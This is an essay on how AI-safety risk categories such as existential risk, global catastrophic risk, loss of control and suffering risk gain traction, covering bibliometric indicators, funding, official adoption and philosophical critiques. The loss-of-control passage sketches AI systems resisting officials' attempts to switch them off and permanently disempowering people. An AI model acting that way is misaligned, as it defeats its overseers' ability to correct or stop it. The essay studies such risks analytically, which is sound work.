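# How new risk categories gain or fail to gain traction in AI safety

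## What a risk category is and how its spread is measured

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. To divide up and rank their work, they sort the possible harms into risk categories, which are named classes of bad outcomes or of routes to them. The best known is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Newer ones include suffering risk, or s-risk (suffering on a cosmically significant scale), value lock-in (a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future) and gradual disempowerment (the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them).

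The name for a risk category usually starts with one person or a few, in a paper or a blog post. Ten years later, the category may have become a small field with its own grants, workshops and a paragraph in a government report, or nobody may link to the original post. Most labels fall between these extremes, and whether they have traction, meaning measurable uptake in publications, communities, funding or official documents, depends a good deal on what one counts.

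### Outcomes, routes and properties

Part of the trouble is that the labels name different kinds of things. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four senses of "risk": an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expected harm (probability times consequence). The last two are numbers. Labels mostly use the first two senses, naming either an event or a cause.

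Risk categories describe different kinds of things. Human extinction is an outcome. Loss of control is a route to harm, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but the term doesn't specify how much harm follows. Value lock-in refers to a property, permanence, that very different futures could share. The locked-in values might be cruel or merely mediocre, and the worry is that nobody could correct them afterwards. Existential risk combines an outcome with a property. On the usual definition, a worldwide dictatorship can qualify if it lasts forever, but not if it collapses after forty years and leaves humanity's prospects intact.

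Different paths can also lead to the same outcome. Kasirzadeh contrasts two that end in existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" path, a very capable AI causes one abrupt catastrophe. On the "accumulative" path, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks and declining trust in institutions weaken societies until a modest shock causes a collapse from which they never recover. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and anyone who uses that definition will classify the accumulative path as a social or ethical risk. They will then count fewer papers on existential risk, even though nobody's view of the danger has changed.

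Suppose a government hands its power grid, its courts and much of its army to AI systems. The systems pursue aims that no official intended, officials try and fail to switch them off, and the arrangement becomes permanent, leaving people alive but without a say. This scenario counts as loss of control because of how it happens, and as an existential catastrophe because of how it ends. It is also value lock-in if the systems' aims now determine which values shape the future, and gradual disempowerment if the handover took decades. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an engineering method of accident analysis to AI, points out that much of the writing on loss of control could also count as writing on existential risk. A single paper may therefore be counted under several categories, and the label in its title may depend more on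 the intended readers than on the scenario.

### Who coins labels and who adopts them

Academic philosophers and computer scientists coin many of the labels, but much of the early discussion took place online. Kasirzadeh traces the post-2000 debate on existential risk from AI to informal writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later systematized. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a discussion site where people still post research on AI risk. The closely related EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good extra effort would do and that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that this movement, which treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority, has heavily influenced the field's course. Its funders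 look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, so the lack of existing work on a new risk counts in favor of funding it. AI companies use labels in their published safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Governments adopt them in laws, reports and the remits of their AI safety institutes. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a critique of the field's narrow scope, calls the community "dynamic, yet insular" and notes that it grew up mainly outside universities. An idea can therefore be well known in one of these places and unknown in another.

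### Four indicators

**Publications and citations.** Researchers can measure a category's spread by choosing a phrase or definition, searching a database for it, discarding false hits, counting the remaining papers by year, and looking up how often other papers cite the founding text. Every step requires judgment. For example, "alignment" can mean fitting an AI's goals to human values or lining up two images, and Jehn, Engler and colleagues, who surveyed research on catastrophic risk, had to discard whole clusters of papers that used "existential risk" to mean something else.

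Silva tried to avoid this problem by having a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. A second model re-coded samples, and a human settled their disagreements. This method is better than matching keywords, but it still misses risks discussed only in the body of a paper.

Counting uses of a phrase can also combine different meanings. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects definitions of "loss of control". Some sources use it to mean losing human oversight of AI systems, others to mean AI actively undermining human control, and one to mean "scheming", roughly an AI pursuing hidden aims. The paper proposes a broader definition, under which people could lose control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, because of disruption caused by AI, even if no AI gains control of anything.

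Citation counts also have a weakness, because a paper that cites a concept to argue against it adds as much to the total as one that builds on it. Partly for this reason, Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom instead of citations, which they called imperfect signals of how readers received a work.

Database searches miss work that was never formally published. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, an early attempt to measure the field, observed that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which made ideas harder to share and easier to reinvent. They also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, had decided to keep most of its work unpublished for security reasons. Searches can also miss papers that use older terms. *A Structured Approach to Safety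 Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its search found 112 studies, and the reviewers added seven by hand. Several of the seven used terms that predate the current ones, and others were outside the databases. The review counts the seven among the influential or foundational works, whose omission would most distort the history of a label.

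**Community adoption.** Forum posts fill part of that gap. LessWrong and the EA Forum let users tag posts by topic, so one can count the posts under a tag and see when they appeared. The number of different authors is more useful, because eighty posts by three people don't show wide adoption. Career advice is another sign. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that grew out of effective altruism, publishes a ranked list of the problems it thinks people should work on, and a place on that list can steer newcomers towards a topic. Workshops and fellowships on a topic show that their organisers expected enough people to take part.

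All of these measures cover a self-selected population. Users can tag old posts years later, which makes a label look older than it is, and a handful of editors decide what goes on a career list. Popularity in one community also does not necessarily carry over to its neighbours. In Roytburg and Miller's network of authors from twelve conferences, 83% of collaborations were within either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination. For example, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) note in *Brainrot* that deskilling, the decay of people's abilities as they rely on AI, has had considerable attention from academics and the media, but they could not find any papers on it in the proceedings of the leading technical AI conferences.

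**Money.** Grants and dedicated organisations are harder to fake than a forum tag, since somebody has to give up something else to pay for them. An organisation with the label in its mission also keeps producing work after the first enthusiasm has passed. But money meant to address one risk is often labelled as something else. A funder who fears an AI takeover may pay for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and neither the grant nor the resulting papers need mention takeover. Interpretability is the largest single topic in Silva's data, with 761 of 2,182 safety papers, and 37% of all safety abstracts describe no harm, which suggests this might be common. General support for an organisation is just as hard to assign to one risk, and outsiders seldom see what companies spend internally. Grant totals can also reflect the conviction of one wealthy donor, which is real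 but fragile traction.

**Official use.** A government or company that adopts a label can attach consequences to it. Silva finds that AI developers' safety frameworks converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Each comes with capability thresholds meant to trigger safeguards. Most frameworks have no such trigger for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it. Counting documents doesn't show whether each one only mentions a danger, defines it, or requires someone to act on it. For example, when Chalkidis and Søgaard searched company documentation for safety topics, they counted any discussion, test or stated intention, even if the company had done nothing about the threat. Officials may also address a danger without using its research name, or use the name without the definition.

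The four indicators can point in opposite directions, since a label can be officially adopted without being the subject of much academic publication, or the reverse. Company frameworks focus on catastrophic capabilities, but only 28 of the 2,182 papers in Silva's sample (1.3%) have control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk as their main topic. Silva interprets this as the field neglecting the catastrophes it invokes. That may be right, but the sample includes only peer-reviewed conference papers and counts each under one main topic, and a good deal of this work probably appears in company reports, preprints and forum posts.

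### Correcting for the growth of the field

Even a clean count needs a denominator. Suppose 10 papers use a label in a year when the whole literature has 1,000 papers, and some years later 150 papers use it in a literature of 15,000. The label's papers have grown fifteenfold. Its share was 1% and is still 1%. In general

growth in share = growth in the label's papers ÷ growth in all papers,

which here is 15 ÷ 15 = 1, or no movement at all. Fifteenfold is a realistic figure, being about the rise that Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, report for their subject between 2010 and 2023. And AI research as a whole has grown nearly as fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the tenfold rise is a little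 too high, but a label that grew fifteenfold at those conferences over that decade would have raised its share by only about half.

Recent conference figures show how far the two measures can diverge.

| What the study counted | Papers, first and last year | Growth in papers | Share, first and last year | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2020–2025 (Silva) | 34 → 1,282 | 38× | 0.5% → 6.4% of all papers | 13× |
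| AI ethics, 2020–2025 (Silva) | 318 → 1,213 | 3.8× | 4.6% → 6.0% of all papers | 1.3× |
| Race-focused ethics papers, 2020–2025 (Silva) | 17 → 69 | 4.1× | 5.3% → 5.7% of ethics papers | 1.1× |
| AI safety, 2022–2025 (Chalkidis and Søgaard) | about 600 → over 2,000 | over 3× | 9% → 12% of all papers | 1.3× |

Research on race and AI quadrupled in five years but barely changed as a share of AI ethics research. By Silva's count, safety research rose 38-fold, or 13-fold after correcting for the growth of the field. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who cover many of the same conferences, find a slow rise from a much higher base. The studies start in different years, but most of the difference comes from how they define safety. Silva counts only work on highly capable systems (misalignment, misuse, loss of control and the like), while Chalkidis and Søgaard search for keywords across a range that includes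 hate speech and factual errors. Safety was already an established topic in 2022 under the broad definition, but still made up only 1.5% of papers in 2023 under the narrow one. Correcting for the size of the field doesn't settle which definition is right.

Counts from 2026 need even more care, because the effort needed to produce a paper has changed. arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), its announcement of new limits on authors. Submissions took eight years to double and then only two to double again. A label that appeared in twice as many submissions in September 2026 as in September 2024 has therefore not increased its share of the total, and may well have lost share within its own field.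 闻乐 (2026), reporting on the announcement for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, notes that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years, while other categories roughly doubled. Measured against that category, the label has lost about two thirds of its share. The denominator can also be misreported, as when Gault (2026) attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole.

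Boboris explains that before AI tools, a person could produce only so many papers in practice. That limit made paper counts a tolerable proxy for human effort. arXiv now reports more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors splitting one study into several articles, so five new papers on a risk may represent one researcher's month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month since October 1, 2026, but total submissions still rose to 42,152 that month.

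An earlier rule has the opposite effect. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after they pass peer review at a journal or conference (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Papers that propose new risk categories are very often position papers. Insubstantial follow-up papers may therefore make a label coined in 2026 look stronger than it is, while peer review may make it look weaker by delaying the papers that set out its main claims. Both problems have less effect on shares of peer-reviewed papers and counts of distinct authors.

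Age also distorts the comparison. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) suggests that papers published after 2020 may look poorly cited because other researchers have not yet had time to cite them. Researchers have been citing work on existential risk since 2002 and work on gradual disempowerment since January 2025. A fairer comparison would use each category's citation count at the same age and adjust for the far larger number of papers that can now cite it.

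## Existential risk, from a 2002 paper to a public warning

People worried about the end of humanity long before anyone called it an existential risk. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, goes back to Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, the scientists who warned in 1955 that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and the researchers who described nuclear winter in the 1980s. Most of these people had one disaster in mind. Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field to 2002, when Nick Bostrom published a paper that grouped all such disasters together as existential risks.

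### The 2002 definition and its four subtypes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be "endurable" or "terminal". People can recover from or cope with an endurable risk, whereas a terminal one kills or permanently cripples its victims. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinner ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. If one occurred, it would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

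Under the second half of that definition, even a peaceful world in which technology stands still forever is an existential disaster, because Bostrom's idea of humanity's potential includes becoming "posthuman", with much greater abilities and much longer lives than people have now. He classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

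Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The names were inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and by the title of a book on general relativity. In 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he replaced them with four classes that have plainer names and match the old ones only roughly.

| 2002 subtype | What happens | An example from 2002 | Nearest class in 2013 |
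|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases self-replicating nanorobots that eat the biosphere | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but can never become posthuman | A stable world government stops technological progress | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a sliver of what is possible and desirable | A few people choose the goals of the first superintelligence | Flawed realisation |
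| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition favours beings that spend nothing on art, play or other "hobbies" | Flawed realisation, or subsequent ruination |

The term "existential risk" caught on, but the names of its four categories didn't, even with Bostrom, who invented them. This is probably partly because three of the four make sense only to readers who share his interest in posthumanity. Another reason is that a single danger can fall under several categories. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and pursues faulty goals. Someone working to prevent the faulty goals doesn't need to know which outcome would follow.

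According to Beard and Torres, researchers instead organised the field by cause, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus. For each cause, they traced the steps from the trigger to the catastrophe and looked for one to block. This let people use expertise they already had, so a virologist could work on engineered pandemics. No profession corresponds in the same way to "whimpers", one of the 2002 paper's categories.

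### From a definition to a ranking

Bostrom's definition of existential risk did not by itself give anyone a reason to change jobs, but his later argument did. The 2002 paper already contained a rule of thumb he called maxipok, under which altruists should maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) based the case for reducing existential risk on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page traces LessWrong's focus on the subject to that paper and its advice to utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

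The titles of later papers show the change of purpose. *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom, 2011) aimed to elaborate a concept, although its abstract already asserts that small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Another version from that year was titled *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*. The published version of 2013 calls the task a "global priority".

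The 2013 argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes, whereas he saw a bigger one between the last two because only the third also prevents all later generations from existing.

Bostrom then puts numbers on those generations. The calculation is

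expected lives saved = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × lives at stake.

Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Now suppose that some project lowers the probability of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the two gives 10⁸, so the project is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. A second estimate includes minds that run on computers across the reachable universe and arrives at 10⁵² lives. Bostrom gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right and shrinks the reduction in risk to a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He says the result is still worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". (That is 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs in fact multiply to 10³⁰.)

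Bostrom writes that one might argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than the certain saving of a billion lives. This made the label very useful to effective altruists, who now had an argument that one cause was many orders of magnitude more important than the rest. As evidence that the cause was neglected, Bostrom also included a bar chart showing far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction.

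Bostrom's simple arithmetic assumes that value adds up across lives, and that a life counts the same whether it is already under way or may begin in a million years. Many philosophers deny that people who may never exist have such a claim on the living. Others accept the assumptions but distrust the method. Beard and Torres describe a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause immense suffering unless you do as he asks. You think he is lying, but if his threat is big enough, even a tiny chance that he isn't will dominate the calculation, and you have to obey.

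The astronomical figures also require the risk of catastrophe to fall close to zero at some point and stay there. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and in every later century. Humanity can then expect to survive five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six. An extra century of human life is a large gain, but it is far smaller than 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom gives reasons to expect that the risk would fall and stay low. A civilisation with settlements on many planets couldn't lose them all to one local disaster, would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and would have superintelligent advice. These are guesses about a very distant society, and much of the argument depends on them.

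Bostrom also gives reasons extinction would be bad that don't depend on counting future people. It would frustrate the strong preferences of people alive today, end a shared human project thousands of years old, and break a duty to pass on what earlier generations left. These reasons make extinction very bad on most moral views, but they don't show that it outweighs everything else.

### The institutes and the books

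Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning and grant-making organisation, in 2014. Beard and Torres credit effective altruism with much of the money and many of the people behind the field's growth in these years. They also note that the field's founders had been transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, whereas effective altruists had no prior commitment to that goal. Many effective altruists came to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, by asking how to help the most people.

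In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes respectively, traced the field's funding. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million. By December 2021 it had also granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. A few very rich people had therefore paid for most of the label's institutional presence that Cremer and Kemp could trace. This makes the label strong on the money indicator, but also fragile because it depends on so few donors.

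Two books took the idea to general readers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers a single danger, superintelligent AI, and Jehn and colleagues found that it has more citations than the works that introduced the field's two main terms. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord covers the full range of dangers and estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, with AI as the largest contributor. Ord also shortened the definition, making it easy to remember and removing the need for a view on posthumanity. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia.

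By Cremer and Kemp's count, Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different way of thinking about such risks had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and the 2018 paper was much newer, but the gap is still very wide. By the time the Oxford institute closed in 2024, the label no longer depended on it.

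### Global catastrophic risk, the sister term

Bostrom also helped launch the main alternative. In 2008 he and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume about risks of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Later authors have often added a threshold, such as the death of 10% of the world's population. Every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk, but the reverse doesn't hold. The Black Death, for example, meets most definitions of a global catastrophe, but humanity recovered from it.

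Whether this difference matters depends on how seriously one takes the expected-value argument. In 2002 Bostrom described the world wars and the great epidemics as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they hadn't determined the fate of the species. In 2013 he listed research on global catastrophes with little existential risk among the ways money might be misspent. Ord is milder and regards lesser catastrophes as "risk factors" that can make an existential one more likely. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anybody can tell existential catastrophes from lesser ones. Forecasters struggle to predict economic output a year ahead, so it is hard to see how they could predict which pandemic or war civilisation would recover from.

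The related term "global catastrophic risk" has led to more specific ones. Biosecurity researchers introduced "global catastrophic biological risk" in 2017, and food researchers have since added "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" and "global catastrophic food failure". Each gives a small community a shared term. "Global catastrophic risk" also suits government better than "existential risk", perhaps because officials can plan for a disaster that their government would survive. The United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which led to an assessment by the research organisation RAND covering AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

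### Counting the literature

The fullest measurement of the use of both terms is a review by Jehn and colleagues. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents with either phrase in the title, abstract or, where the catalogue had it, full text, and got 3,437 results.

They sorted these by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. Widely cited references count for less, because the software divides the weight of each shared reference by the number of times it is cited across the whole collection. If 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, two documents that share that reference gain a link of only 1/200, while two that share a report no other document cites gain a link of 1/2. Without this correction, a few classics would link nearly all the documents. A clustering program then uses the summed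 links to divide the documents into groups.

About half of the documents had too little in common with the rest to join the network. The team read through these by hand so as not to miss anything important. Of the clusters that did form, they rejected eight as irrelevant and another three because hardly any of the documents in them were relevant. Ten remained:

- foundations
- artificial intelligence
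- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning and risk
- emerging biotechnologies

AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and it comes up in nearly all the other clusters. In 2002, Bostrom gave badly programmed superintelligence only one short paragraph and ranked it below nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. Neither nuclear war nor ecological collapse has its own cluster, although fear of nuclear war gave rise to thinking about existential risk. Jehn and colleagues suggest that both subjects already had large research communities that didn't need a new label. AI risk had no such community, so people who worked on it had more to gain from a new label.

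The number of documents rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some are false positives or mention the terms only in passing, but a separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend. The count dropped in 2020, although the number of papers in science as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased that year, while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues think the count probably dropped because researchers switched to work on COVID-19, some of it outside academia.

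Existential risk research is a small field. Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after a catastrophe, have published the most. A handful of authors write most of the documents in the foundations and food clusters, so growth there is partly due to the same people publishing more. Authorship is less concentrated in the other clusters. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications. About three quarters of all authors are men, including the ten most prolific.

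Searching for "global catastrophic risk" finds the right papers much more reliably than searching for "existential risk". Authors nearly always use the first term in the same sense as the 2008 volume, whereas "existential risk" can also refer to a threat to one patient's life or to the future of an industry. Even in the ten clusters that survived the screening, most of the pandemic papers use it loosely, for anything very dangerous. Only two documents in the climate cluster discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be, and one of them applies the term to threats to the survival of an individual, a community or a state. A raw count of the phrase therefore exaggerates how widely Bostrom's concept has spread.

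The search also misses forum posts, as well as studies of specific dangers that don't use the general term. One of the reviewers' own papers, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, uses neither phrase.

The field also has no journal of its own. *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish the most papers overall, but *Futures* serves only the foundations cluster and *AI & Society* only the clusters on AI and on reasoning. Jehn and colleagues want more conferences, perhaps an open-access journal, and "global catastrophic risk" as the field's standard name, with "existential risk" kept for the extreme case. Their evidence on false positives supports the last proposal. It also fits a view already held by Luke Kemp, who co-wrote both this review and the 2021 critique.

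### Extinction becomes a public warning

Politicians were using the term before most voters had heard of it. Cremer and Kemp report that Boris Johnson cited Ord while prime minister of Britain, and that the UN Secretary-General referred to existential risks in a report on the UN's future. The audience grew much larger on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

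The statement shares the phrase "global priority" with the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper but leaves out the word "existential". That was probably wise, because people who disagree about posthumanity, population ethics and the value of lives a billion years from now can all sign a sentence against extinction. Within four months, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

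Since then the idea has spread more widely than the term. The UN's Pact for the Future, which member states adopted in September 2024, mentions existential risks by name. But Jehn and colleagues point out that much of the pact was still at the planning stage, and that many countries leave such dangers out of their national risk assessments. Officials more often write about catastrophic risk or loss of control. In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, explicitly included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk. The April 2025 version instead uses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dangers that Silva found in most company frameworks are also ways a disaster could happen, which are easier to test for than lost potential.

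Campaigners continued to warn of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Extinction comes last in the call's list of dangers, after economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of freedom and control.

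### The quarrel over what the definition assumes

Cremer and Kemp argue that the concept of existential risk is tied to a philosophy most people don't hold. They call this philosophy the techno-utopian approach and say it rests on transhumanism, strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future can outweigh everything else) and total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being and so favours creating more happy people. None of these is a majority view. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism.

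Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Under Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as dying out in a nuclear war. They are surely right that most people would find that absurd.

Ord's definition avoids the problem by leaving "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp consider this circular, because nobody can protect humanity's potential without some idea of what it consists of. They also worry about what people might do in the name of survival. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a safeguard against technologies that would let a few individuals destroy civilisation, but an authoritarian government could use the same surveillance for other purposes. His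 2002 paper defends a pre-emptive attack on a sovereign state in an extreme case involving nanotechnology.

Bostrom had anticipated some of this. He concedes in the 2013 paper that existential risk is partly an evaluative notion, and compares it with "democracy", a term people use without agreeing on every case. He warns that talk of speculative dangers could serve as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties. He also argues that uncertainty about values is a reason to keep humanity's options open. This last point partly resolves the circularity, because a person doesn't need a full theory of the good to see that an asteroid strike would destroy most of the things that might be good. Cremer and Kemp grant that nearly everyone has reason to oppose extinction, and that an unpopular premise may still be true.

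All outcomes short of extinction remain in dispute, and for these it does matter who decides which futures count as failures. Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the subject into four parts: the causes of global catastrophes, the causes of extinction, the ethics of extinction, and the ethics of different kinds of society. Scientists could then study the first two without settling the others. The proposal is sensible for asteroids but helps less with a permanent dictatorship, because identifying one as a catastrophe requires a judgement about what makes a society bad.

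Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, and Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field, make a harsher charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that together they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, by promising utopia and warning of extinction. They want developers to build systems with a limited, testable purpose instead, and they think talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

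The history explains where the vocabulary came from, but it can't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because a warning can be true even if its origins are disreputable. The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp could fairly complain that *The Precipice* recommended research on safe general AI rather than delay. But by 2025 the Future of Life Institute wanted superintelligence prohibited, and Yudkowsky, whom Beard and Torres place among the early singularitarians, was campaigning to stop it. It is hard to describe either as part of a drive to build superintelligence.

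### What "extinction" left without a name

The public warning completed a narrowing of "existential risk" to mean extinction, which had begun much earlier. In 2013 Bostrom observed that most discussion of existential risk concerned only human extinction, the first of his four classes. Jehn and colleagues found the same in their AI cluster, where most documents use the term "existential risk" but focus on extinction without distinguishing the two. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although his figure also includes collapse and dystopia.

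Philosophers have tried to keep the wider meaning. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in 2015 that an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They consider a global totalitarian state that oppresses people for a time and then falls. Bostrom's definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe, since humanity recovered. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the state's rise to power as one, because it made the chances of a good future collapse, and its fall as the opposite, an "existential hope". Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares four broad ways to define the term. She concludes that the first, which covers extinction alone, is a useful concept but omits outcomes that worry analysts at least as much.

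Several of those outcomes were in the 2002 paper. Bostrom's shrieks include a repressive world regime that never falls, and a small group that shapes the whole future by choosing the goals of the first superintelligence. His main whimper is a slow process in which competition among machine minds and uploaded humans wears away what people care about. He added that near-term choices might make this process impossible to stop. Later authors described much the same dangers as value lock-in, extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment. Anyone who wanted to discuss these dangers separately needed a new term once most of the audience for "existential risk" took it to mean extinction, and "shriek" and "whimper" had dropped out of use.

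In the 2013 paper, Bostrom extends his grid of risks beyond death to a level of severity he labels "hellish", for states worse than not existing. He says in a note that the article will not explore it. Those who did explore it called it suffering risk.

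## Suffering risk (s-risk) and the small community that works on it

Much of the early work on s-risks came from Brian Tomasik, who began posting essays on utilitarianism to his website in 2006 and left a job at Microsoft in 2013 to do research. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he asked whether humanity would increase or reduce the suffering in the universe if it survived and settled space. He put the chance of an increase at about 70%, without weighing happiness against suffering.

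Settlers might bring wild animals to other planets, where many would die in pain soon after birth, as they do on Earth. Scientists might simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. An advanced AI might depend on huge numbers of "suffering subroutines", learning programs similar enough to the pain circuits in our brains that we would say they suffer.

Tomasik considered the objection that if humans stay at home, a less compassionate alien civilisation may settle the same region. He gave alien colonisation a value of −1 and colonisation guided by human values a value of −0.5. But human values might lose control of the process, for example to a rogue AI, and he assumed the result would then be as bad as alien colonisation. If the chance of that is one half, colonisation from Earth has an expected value of

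(0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × −0.5) = −0.75.

On these figures, human colonisation reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%, and Tomasik found a chance that high hard to believe. The inputs are guesses, and he conceded that other guesses would reverse the answer.

He nevertheless advised people who shared his concern not to fight space colonisation, because they would almost certainly lose and would make enemies of the people who will decide how it happens. He preferred a bargain in which they accept colonisation in exchange for safeguards against suffering.

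### Who coined the abbreviation

In July 2013 Tomasik ran a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The Foundational Research Institute began that month with volunteers and became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. Its *Transparency* page gives its expenses for 2014 as $28,422.

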